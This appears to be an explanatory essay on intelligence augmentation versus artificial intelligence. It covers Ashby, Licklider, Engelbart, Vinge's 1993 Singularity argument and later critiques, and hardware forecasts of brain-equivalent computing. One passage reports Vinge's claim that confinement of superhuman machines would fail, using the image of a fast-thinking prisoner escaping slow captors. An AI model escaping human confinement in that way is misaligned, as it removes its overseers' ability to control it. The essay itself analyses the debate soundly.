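# Intelligence Augmentation and the Claim That Superhuman Intelligence Is Inevitable Within a Generation

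## What is intelligence augmentation, and how does it differ from artificial intelligence?

Intelligence augmentation (IA), also called intelligence amplification, means increasing what people can do intellectually, by giving them tools or by changing the people themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine system that does intellectual work itself, whether or not a person directs it.

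Intelligence augmentation (IA) increases what a person can do, alone or with a tool, while artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine's ability to do something without a person. Learning algebra is IA because the learner gains the ability herself. An accountant using a spreadsheet is also IA, because she would be slow without it and it does nothing until she uses it. A chess program that beats its own programmers is AI because it plays without their help.

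The distinction matters in a long-running debate about superhuman intelligence. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected it to emerge within about thirty years, either in people, through intelligence augmentation (IA), or in machines, through artificial intelligence (AI).

Augmentation comes in four main kinds. Software tools, from spreadsheets to chatbots, do part of a mental task while a person directs the rest. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) link the brain to a computer, reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Drugs and training work on the brain a person already has, over periods ranging from a few hours for a stimulant to many years for schooling. Genetic methods (choosing among embryos or editing DNA) would mostly affect people not yet born.

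### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The word "amplifier" came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from an analogy with muscle. A workman's own body supplies about a tenth of a horsepower, but at work he has a thousand horsepower available, ten thousand times as much. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

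Ashby's account of how to amplify intelligence rests on the idea that solving a problem is a matter of selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. A child doodling mathematical symbols at random will sooner or later write down a true equation, along with many false ones, but cannot throw out the false ones. Ashby therefore proposes amplifying selection, and he illustrates how this could work with a telephone call. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, chooses Green. Picking one of two options is one bit of selection. That choice leads to a much larger selection when his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is about 15.6 bits because 2 to the power of 15.6 is roughly 50,000.

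A designer could do the same with a machine. He states the conditions he wants, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and builds a device that tries one arrangement after another and stops only when those conditions hold. Ashby demonstrated the principle on a small scale with the Homeostat, four linked boxes of components with about 300,000 random settings. When someone disturbed it, the machine tried settings until its four needles returned to the centre, and its designer did not know in advance which setting would work.

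One objection is that the search would take too long. A problem with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, more than any machine could ever try. Ashby answered that many problems can be solved in parts. If the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He had reasons to think that social and economic problems often divide this way, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

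By the definitions above, Ashby's amplifier is an AI, so one of the founding texts of IA is largely a design for an AI. Once built, the amplifier does the selecting by itself, and the person who switched it on is no more intelligent than before.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, envisioned a partnership between people and computers. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a log of his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures into comparable form and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours calculating, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He acknowledged that a sample of one is weak evidence, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form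 the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the clerical work in between.

Licklider expected this partnership to be a "fairly long interim", and was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone. He used an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would first do militarily significant thinking around 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he did commit himself to the order of events, with augmentation first and machines on their own afterwards.

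The fullest early treatment of intelligence augmentation is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse. It defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. This included finding solutions faster, finding better ones and solving problems that had seemed hopeless. In Engelbart's scheme, people already have four means of augmenting their abilities: artifacts, which are physical objects, including those that hold and move symbols; language, which is the concepts a person thinks with and the symbols for them; methodology, which covers procedures and strategies; and training, which makes someone skilled in the other three.

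A person equipped with all this forms a system, and Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the system as a whole. He did not try to raise what he called native intelligence. His idea is therefore narrower than today's, which also includes implants and genetic changes, although he allowed in passing that some research might include special drugs.

Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and he had to write larger when he hurried. He guessed that if nobody had ever had a handier pen, a civilisation's record-keeping and habits of reasoning would have developed differently. The experiment showed only that writing is harder with a brick attached, and the rest is conjecture. But it illustrates his claim that a better tool changes the kind of thinking people attempt as well as how fast they do it.

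The most influential part of the report is about improving the means of improvement. Engelbart recommended that a group of four to six people begin by building tools for computer programming, because building such tools is itself programming. The group would use each success in its own work, making the next one easier. He called this regeneration, and complained that most people who thought about computer aids imagined only a "one-pass improvement", a single gain that led to no others. He had no results yet, only a hypothesis that he wanted tested. The report's most striking figure, that three augmented colleagues might be ten times as effective as three unaided ones, comes from a fictional dialogue.

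### Two removal tests

With most modern software it is not obvious whether the ability sits in the person, the pair or the machine. Two thought experiments help.

One way to distinguish intelligence augmentation from AI is to remove the human and see whether performance falls. If the work goes on just as well, the ability was in the machine and the case is AI. The person was contributing something if the work stops or gets worse.

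A person has acquired an ability herself if she keeps the gain when she no longer has the tool. If her performance returns to its earlier level, the ability belonged to the person and the machine together, or to the machine alone.

Suppose a person scores H on some task alone, the machine scores M alone, and the two together score P. The tool gain is P − H, the person's improvement while using the tool. The human's contribution is P − M, which is what the human-removal test measures. The lasting gain is the person's unaided score after a period of using the tool minus her unaided score before it. Complementarity means that P is larger than both H and M.

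The tool gain can be positive even when the human's contribution is negative. Suppose a doctor alone gets 60 diagnoses right out of 100, a program alone gets 80, and the doctor using the program gets 75. The tool gain is 15, but the human's contribution is minus 5, so patients would do better with the program alone. Because a tool gain does not show that the human is adding anything, studies of people working with AI need to measure the machine alone as well.

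In educational research, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) made a similar distinction in *Partners in Cognition* between effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works with it, and effects "of" it, which remain when the person works without it. They argued that both depend on whether the person engages mindfully in the partnership. They also asked whether intelligence is a property of the individual, a view that stresses what the learner takes away, or of the joint system, a view that stresses how the person and technology perform together.

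A pocket calculator is a clear example of IA. It does nothing until a person chooses a calculation, and without it the person has to go back to pencil and paper. Together they can divide seven-digit numbers in a second, so the tool gain is large, but there is little or no lasting gain. The lasting gain could even be negative if years of using the calculator have weakened the person's mental arithmetic.

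A chatbot is harder to classify as IA or AI because the answer depends on how someone uses it. Suppose a student types one line of instructions and hands in the essay that comes back. If anyone else had pasted in the assignment, the essay would be about as good, so the ability was in the machine, even though her grade went up. Another student writes her own draft, asks the same chatbot for objections, and rewrites the weak parts. The essay would lose its argument without her, and she may still be better at spotting a weak paragraph next time, even if the chatbot is taken away. The tests therefore have to classify uses of a product rather than the product itself.

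A coding agent is a program that writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, while an engineer sets the task and checks the result. Without the agent, the engineer goes back to writing code at her old pace, so her gain may last only as long as she has the tool. The effect of removing the engineer depends on the job and on how long she is gone. The agent may finish a well-specified, hour-long task just as well without her. Over a year the loss could be severe, because nobody would be choosing what to build or noticing that the agent had solved the wrong problem.

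The line between IA and AI blurs here, as it did long before coding agents existed. Licklider used North's earlier phrase "mechanically extended man" for systems in which a person supplies the direction and machines extend the arm or the eye. He contrasted these with the "humanly extended machines" of his own day, large control systems in which operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. An engineer with a coding agent can move from the first kind of system to the second over a few years without a change of job title, because the agent can do more without her. The human's contribution, P − M, shrinks gradually, and no particular value marks the border between IA and AI.

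The tool-removal test is also hard to apply when the tool can't be removed. Engelbart counted language and method as means of augmentation, but nobody can take English away from an adult to see how well she reasons without it. The same is true of an edited gene. In these cases the tool has become part of the person, so it seems reasonable to count the whole effect as a lasting gain.

### What an IQ score measures

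Claims about augmentation often use IQ points. An IQ test is a set of tasks in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Test makers convert the raw results so that each age group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population, of 15. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, or between 85 and 115. Roughly 2 percent score above 130, and about one person in 740 scores above 145.

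Researchers report gains in standard deviations (SD) to compare tests with different scales. A gain of 0.2 SD is 3 IQ points, which moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A gain of a full SD, or 15 points, moves the same person to the 84th. Small shifts in the average have large effects at the top. If a whole population gained 15 points, the share of people above 145 on the old scale would rise about seventeenfold.

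IQ scores predict how people do in school and, to a lesser extent, at work. They don't measure most of what a person knows about her field, or her persistence, honesty or judgement about which problems deserve attention. Practising the test can raise a score without making anybody better at anything else. People take the test without aids, so using a calculator or a chatbot doesn't raise their IQ unless the benefit lasts when they stop using it.

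An IQ score is also a ranking. It has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and multiplying a score by ten thousand is meaningless. Ashby's IQ of a million is therefore a figure of speech. Ashby also printed a chart of adult scores with hardly anyone above 150 and nobody above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as bounded as human muscle. He may well have been right, but the chart is poor evidence because the gap above 200 results from how test makers build the scale. On a perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the top scorer among eight billion people would score about 195, however intelligent people were in absolute terms. In practice, no test can measure anywhere near that high, because there are too few people to calibrate it on.

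### When augmentation would count as AI-like

Almost any useful tool augments somebody. The interesting claim is that augmentation could do what people expect of advanced AI. For that, the gains would have to be large, spread quickly and compound.

To count as superhuman, an augmented person has to outperform the best unaided humans across a broad range of intellectual work. A calculator is not enough, because it beats every human at arithmetic but does not improve other kinds of thinking. The bell-curve arithmetic above implies that an average person would need to gain around six SDs to pass the best unaided mind on earth. A drug that adds a fifth of one SD would provide one-thirtieth of that gain. These figures only indicate the rough scale, since real ability need not follow the curve that far out.

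The gains also have to reach many users quickly. A software company can send an improved program to a hundred million people in a day, but each implant requires surgery, and the benefits of a genetic change don't arrive until a child grows up. Writing is probably the most powerful augmentation in history, and it took thousands of years to reach most people.

Compounding is what Engelbart called regeneration, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. The pace depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose a team takes twelve months to build tools that make its own work 20 percent faster. If the next 20 percent takes the same effort, the team finishes it in ten months and the one after that in a little over eight. At that rate, an endless series of rounds would fit into six years, though any real project would hit some limit long before then. If each round takes 20 percent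 more effort than the last, every round lasts twelve months and growth is steady. If the effort rises by more than that, each round takes longer than the last, even though every one succeeds. Engelbart had no measurements to show which case applied.

Gains also compound only if they help the people who develop the next improvement. A pill that improved everyone's memory would be a one-time gain unless it also helped chemists find a better pill, and even then the next round would have to wait for clinical trials. Programmers who build programming tools can use each improvement to make the next one much sooner, which is why Engelbart started with them. A coding agent that helps engineers build the next coding agent works the same way, and whether the result is still augmentation depends on how much the work would suffer if the engineers left.

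## What exactly did Vinge claim in 1993, and on what argument?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in the magazine Whole Earth Review that winter.

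He called the event the Singularity. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Vinge meant a point in history where existing ways of predicting the future stop working, because something more intelligent than people is driving events. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he had used the word in Omni magazine in 1983. There he wrote only that greater intelligences would come "soon", and the 1993 paper added a date and an argument.

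### The argument in order

Vinge did not number his premises. Put in order, and close to his wording, they are:

1. Superhuman intelligence could arise by any of four routes: computers that are "awake"; large computer networks together with their users; interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human intellect.
2. If people can build a machine equal to a human, they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.
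3. All the routes except biology depend largely on computer hardware, which has improved along a steady curve for decades.
4. Therefore someone will create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.
5. Such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences at ever shorter intervals.
6. Therefore the human era will end soon after the first one appears.
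7. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets it first.
8. Therefore, if the Singularity can happen, it will.
9. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.
10. Therefore intelligence amplification is very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

The idea of a runaway comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superhuman mind would try things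 out faster still. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible, but it can't show that the speed-up would continue. As with Engelbart's regeneration, that depends on how quickly the problems get harder.

### What supports each claim

The paper contains at least four claims: that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it will come within thirty years, that nobody can prevent it, and that augmentation is the easier way to get there. Any of them could be true while the others are false, but people often quote the paper as a single prediction.

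The case for possibility relies partly on the number of routes, which Vinge called another reason for confidence. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still counted the breadth of the work among the strongest arguments for expecting the Singularity. But having several routes helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the four has a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent. If the three that need better hardware succeed or fail together, there are only two independent chances, and the figure falls to 51 percent. In notes from 2003 that appear in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) also tied biology indirectly to computer hardware, which makes the routes even less independent.

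Vinge based his date on the trend in computer hardware improvement, and he stated it in three slightly different forms. In the abstract, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body of the paper, he predicted that superhuman intelligence itself would be created in that time. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge also gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. This last version is the one to judge him by, since its dates are fixed. He repeated this range in 2003 and 2010.

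Hardware trends can predict when computers will reach a given power, but not when the software will be ready. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His estimate of when hardware would match the brain came from a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence is nearly the same. If parity came late in Moravec's range, that window would leave no time for the software, and Vinge did not estimate how long the software would take.

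Vinge claimed that the Singularity was inevitable if it was possible, but he left open whether it was possible. His argument was based on competition. He expected the work to continue even if every government understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it. Novelists had described laws against building thinking machines, but he thought that such a law, or a custom to the same effect, would only let someone else make the advance.

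This argument does not depend on the hardware curve. If progress in chips had stopped in 1994, rival states and companies would have had just as much reason to look for another way forward. The paper gives no example of a ban that failed, so its premise about how states and companies behave is an assertion. The premise is also specific to automation. An army gains from a better computer as soon as someone switches it on, but it would wait twenty years or more to gain from a genetically altered child, so it is less obvious that competition would push as hard for genetic alteration.

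Vinge argued that safety measures would fail. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a prisoner locked in a house whose captors think a million times more slowly. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous model.

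Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that only thinks faster than a human, and "strong superhumanity" for one of a different quality. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind. His example was a dog's mind, which might run at very high speed for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. An augmentation tool that lets a person do the same thinking in less time would therefore give weak superhumanity at best.

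Vinge held that superhuman intelligence was inevitable in some form, but that its outcome was not fixed. He wrote that small things set off large avalanches, and that the people who start this one can choose some of the initial conditions.

Vinge argued in only a few sentences that augmentation is the easier route. He reasoned that the human brain already works, so building up from it should be easier than working out what humans are and then building machines that are all of that. He offered what he called "conjectural precedent" from biology, including the idea that the first living things began as an adjunct to growing crystals. He also remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. That gain would come from the tool, and it is little evidence of how far the person and workstation together could go beyond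 the test.

This argument has two weak points. First, a head start does not make something easy to extend. Vinge conceded as much in 2010, when he wrote in his notes that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context and that machines and networks had much more headroom than a few billion humans. Second, the argument depends on the assumption that AI researchers would have to understand the mind before they could build one. Evolution produced minds without understanding anything, and in his own paper Vinge imagines researchers whose machine wakes up while they are "just tweaking some parameters". If AI can arrive like that, the main reason for thinking it harder than augmentation no longer holds.

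### His reservations

Vinge also described how he might be wrong, citing two philosophical arguments against machine intelligence. John Searle, an American philosopher, had argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, much as a man could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. Roger Penrose, a British mathematician, had argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Vinge thought if either was right, we might never see a Singularity.

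That is a bigger concession to Searle than necessary. Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands, and a machine that understood nothing could still design better chips than any engineer. Penrose's argument is the more serious objection because it implies a limit on what a computer can do. Both arguments are about machines, so neither rules out improving human intelligence.

Vinge worried more about hardware. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He thought this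 would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

By 2003 he had decided that the strongest objection was one he had left out, which was that people might have the hardware and still be unable to organise it. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). The law puts the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, in proportion to the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

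E = k log H

If hardware doubles every two years, E rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in computers would produce only linear growth in what they can do. Vinge admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness and did not claim that the law was true. In his 1998 replies to critics, he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept engineering them deterministically, he would bet on Murphy's Law. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was more likely. Neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming line by line, look much more like the second case.

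His last reservation is about safety. He had hoped that augmentation would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he could say only that it might give us more options. Augmented individuals could become a "rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans treat competition as deadly, and a machine built from scratch might be more benign. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, credited this worry to a friend, Mike Gannis, and called it valid. He still favoured augmentation, partly because it might help researchers keep up as events accelerated. To address the danger, he proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely.

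### The augmentation projects

Vinge followed the case for augmentation with a list of suggested research projects. He set no deadlines or targets, but most of the projects imply a claim that a study could disprove.

| Project | What it implies | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer teams in chess tournaments | A player with a program plays better than either alone | Compare the team with the program, as well as with the player |
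| Teams for search problems that people usually leave to machines | Human intuition improves the search if the displays are good enough | Run the same problems with and without the person |
| Groupware, meaning software that helps a team work together | The team outperforms its members | Compare the team with its best member |
| Decision support in which the user also guides the program | Two-way systems beat those that only hand down answers | Give both kinds to similar users |
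| The internet as a joint human-machine tool | Large connected groups solve problems that defeat separate experts | Compare the two on the same problems |
| Computer access away from a desk | People will want it and pay for it | Count the users |
| Low-speed brain links | 100 bits per second greatly helps people disabled by stroke | Measure the speed and the benefit in patients |
| High-speed links through the optic nerve | About a million bits per second, given very precise electrodes | Measure the speed in a user |
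| Electronic structures connected to developing animal brains | In the long run, extra senses and new intellectual abilities | Test the animals' behaviour |

Vinge also wanted artists and computers to work together more closely, but it is hard to judge whether that has happened. In 1993 he did not realize that Good's 1965 paper had already proposed human-computer chess teams. He discovered this when he reread the paper ten years later. By then Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had developed matches between computer-assisted players, though as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still excluded such teams.

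The gains on the list vary widely in size. At eight bits per character, 100 bits per second is about 125 words a minute, close to ordinary speech. That would transform life for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can already talk at that speed. Vinge thought a fast link that added to the brain's existing pathways, rather than taking one over, would be "vastly more intractable", so he turned to embryos, whose brains could grow around the device. He had the highest hopes for the internet, which he thought might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list.

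### Two later versions: Hsu and Kurzweil

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist who founded a cognitive genomics laboratory, centres his forecast on genetics in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. His starting point is close to Vinge's argument for augmentation. Hsu suspects that people underestimate how hard AI is, because creating it means searching an almost endless space of possible programs, and evolution needed billions of years and trillions of organisms to find one that was intelligent. That search produced the human genome, which he expects people to improve by choosing and editing embryos. The smarter people would build better machine-learning methods, which would help find more genes to edit.

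Hsu's boldest claim is about how far genome editing could raise intelligence. Thousands of places in the genome each have a small effect on cognitive ability, and he estimates "very roughly" that improving all of them would add 100 standard deviations, for an IQ of over 1,000. No test could give meaning to that number, or to Ashby's IQ of a million. Hsu is much more cautious about timing, saying only that by 2050 the process "will likely have begun". A child whose parents edited her genome in 2050 would start her career in the 2070s.

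Hsu uses the word "inevitably" for the meeting of smarter people and smarter machines, but says only that genetic engineering "will eventually" produce people more intelligent than any genius in history. He doesn't consider whether governments or parents might refuse it, whereas Vinge gave a reason why refusal would fail. Hsu expects ethical concerns to limit experiments on sentient machines, but doesn't ask whether the same concerns would limit experiments on children.

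Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects people to merge their brains with computers and dates the Singularity to about 2045. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he argues that computing was already growing exponentially before the microchip, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He expects this growth to continue until the combined power of all computers exceeds that of human brains, and he expects superhuman AI to appear at about the same time.

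Kurzweil's main claim is a date, and it is more exact than Vinge's 25-year window. He assumes that superhuman intelligence is possible once there is enough computing power. His curve also suggests that it is in some sense inevitable, since a trend that outlived vacuum tubes might outlive silicon. But outlasting a technical limit is not evidence that the trend would survive a decision to stop. Kurzweil and Vinge also differ over speed. Vinge listed Kurzweil under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years, but himself thought a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours was plausible or even likely.

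### The 1998 symposium

Robin Hanson, an American economist, invited 34 people to comment publicly on Vinge's claims. Thirteen replied, and Vinge then answered them (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted comments by eight of them in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. Vinge remarked that most people he met doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, whereas these commenters mainly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

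In his own comment, Hanson disputed the idea of runaway growth in intelligence. Gains speed up without limit only if each improvement is about as easy as the last, and Hanson thought the easy ones would come first. He pointed out that computers had made chip designers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had become harder too. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything greater, since the world's billions of human-level minds had not managed it. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought a superintelligence would have to work through slower people and institutions.

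These objections dispute how fast change would follow superhuman intelligence, not whether such intelligence is possible. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one. He conceded more on unknowability. His replies restate his position as two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a "plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. In a follow-up post in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found that wording hard to object to. The restatement is much weaker than the 1993 paper because it mentions neither 2030 nor the futility of bans.

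Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young enthusiast and later a leading voice warning against superhuman AI, wrote that the Singularity happens to every intelligent species, that it would happen to us, and that it was a good thing. Vinge felt the attraction of this view but distrusted it. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true. He added that both claims are sometimes true, and that the only remedy was to watch events and compare them with the scenarios.

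Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, questioned the choice of curve. He wrote that people had once plotted population, then energy use, and that growth in both had slowed. Next came expansion into space, but people turned to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. He suspected that we pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, and that computing power was only the latest example. Vinge agreed that people do this, but he thought hardware deserved special attention because powerful computers are plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence.

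## Can growth curves tell us when it will arrive?

Vinge dated superhuman intelligence by extending a trend in computer hardware. Other forecasters have extended trends in brain recording, DNA sequencing and AI test scores. These are all trend arguments: forecasts that extend a measured curve to a threshold and assume that crossing the threshold produces the predicted ability. A trend argument has four steps:

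1. Pick something to measure, such as calculations per second.
2. Fit a growth rate to past measurements, usually as a doubling time.
3. Set a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.
4. Assume that the predicted ability arrives when the curve reaches the threshold.

The first three steps give a date by simple arithmetic. If a quantity stands at A, doubles every T years and has to reach B, the wait in years is

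T × log<sub>2</sub>(B / A)

With a doubling time of 18 months, setting the threshold ten times too low makes the forecast date only five years too early. People whose estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore still agree on a date to within ten years. A wrong doubling time can cause a larger error because it changes the whole wait in proportion. If the true doubling time is 24 months, a forecast of 30 years becomes 40.

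The fourth step can't be calculated this way. A town that doubles its library's stock every five years can work out when it will own a million books, but not when its residents will have read them. Forecasters can check a growth rate against each year's data and correct it. They usually can't check the fourth step until the curve has crossed the threshold, so the argument depends most on the step with the least evidence.

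### The hardware curve

At the 1992 workshop, guesses about the gap between the largest computers and the brain ran from three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, to ten, a factor of 10 billion, as Vinge reported. Counting from 1992, steady doubling would close those gaps as follows:

| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 15 years (2007) | 20 years (2012) |
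| 10-billion-fold | 33 | 50 years (2042) | 66 years (2058) |

Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030, fits an 18-month doubling time if the gap was between about 300-fold and 30-million-fold. With a 24-month doubling time, the gap would have to be between about 70-fold and 400,000-fold. For the largest gap, Vinge expected the curve to level off long before 2042.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Hans Moravec, whose estimate most of the workshop accepted, set the threshold by scaling up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue that engineers could already imitate. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large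 as the retina, so matching it takes 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec compared his estimate for the brain with the performance of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This supports the estimate only weakly, since nobody had measured the fraction.

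Moravec had already raised the threshold once. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an earlier figure of about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, which he first wrote up in 1974. He got it by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. At 18 months per doubling, the hundredfold increase delays parity by ten years.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) includes a higher estimate from the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. He counted about 10<sup>14</sup> links between small columns of neurons in the cortex, each carrying about 100 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>16</sup>. Sandberg also objected to scaling up from the retina by volume, because by his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too low, but scaling by neurons would actually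 reduce it to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup>. Moravec answered that volume was the better guide, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
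- scaling up from a part that machines can imitate, as Moravec did
- using the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- using the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide to its capacity

Carlsmith relied mainly on the first, which gave a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He described the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations in an unsettled science. The top of the plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom, a difference of 20 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months, or about 27 years at one every 24 months.

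Carlsmith's figures also help to judge the guesses from 1992. The fastest machine on the first Top500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, was a CM-5 from Thinking Machines, the company that had hosted the workshop. It ran at about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. If a brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the machine fell short by a factor of about 17,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude. A gap of ten orders would put the brain near 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the level Carlsmith thought unlikely.

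The hardware itself arrived roughly on schedule. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used doubling times of 12 and 18 months to forecast when the best supercomputers would match two estimates of the brain's power. He expected them to reach the lower estimate, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and the higher, 10<sup>17</sup>, between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the first figure in 2005, and its Summit passed the second in 2018. Bostrom doubted, however, that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

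### Why the software did not come with the hardware

By 2018 the fastest supercomputers had reached the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain, but no machine could do everything an ordinary office worker does.

Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to store enough information and move it quickly to where the calculations happen. Carlsmith left the limits on storage and data movement out of his estimates, and warned that nobody could use them to determine which actual computers would match a person.

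A larger reason is that somebody has to create the program. Developers now do this mainly by training, in which a system adjusts itself over a very large number of examples. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith describes an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label one picture but needed about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training.

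Suppose a system needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to run, and must run for a thousand 30-year lifetimes to learn enough. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, could run 400 copies at once, but the training would still take 75 years. A forecaster who set the threshold at the computing power of one brain would have been decades too early, even after estimating that power and the growth of hardware perfectly.

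Robin Hanson had raised a related objection in 1998. He pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought the main obstacle was computing power. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and faster computers gave no particular reason to expect progress on those problems. He also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, it would make sense to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

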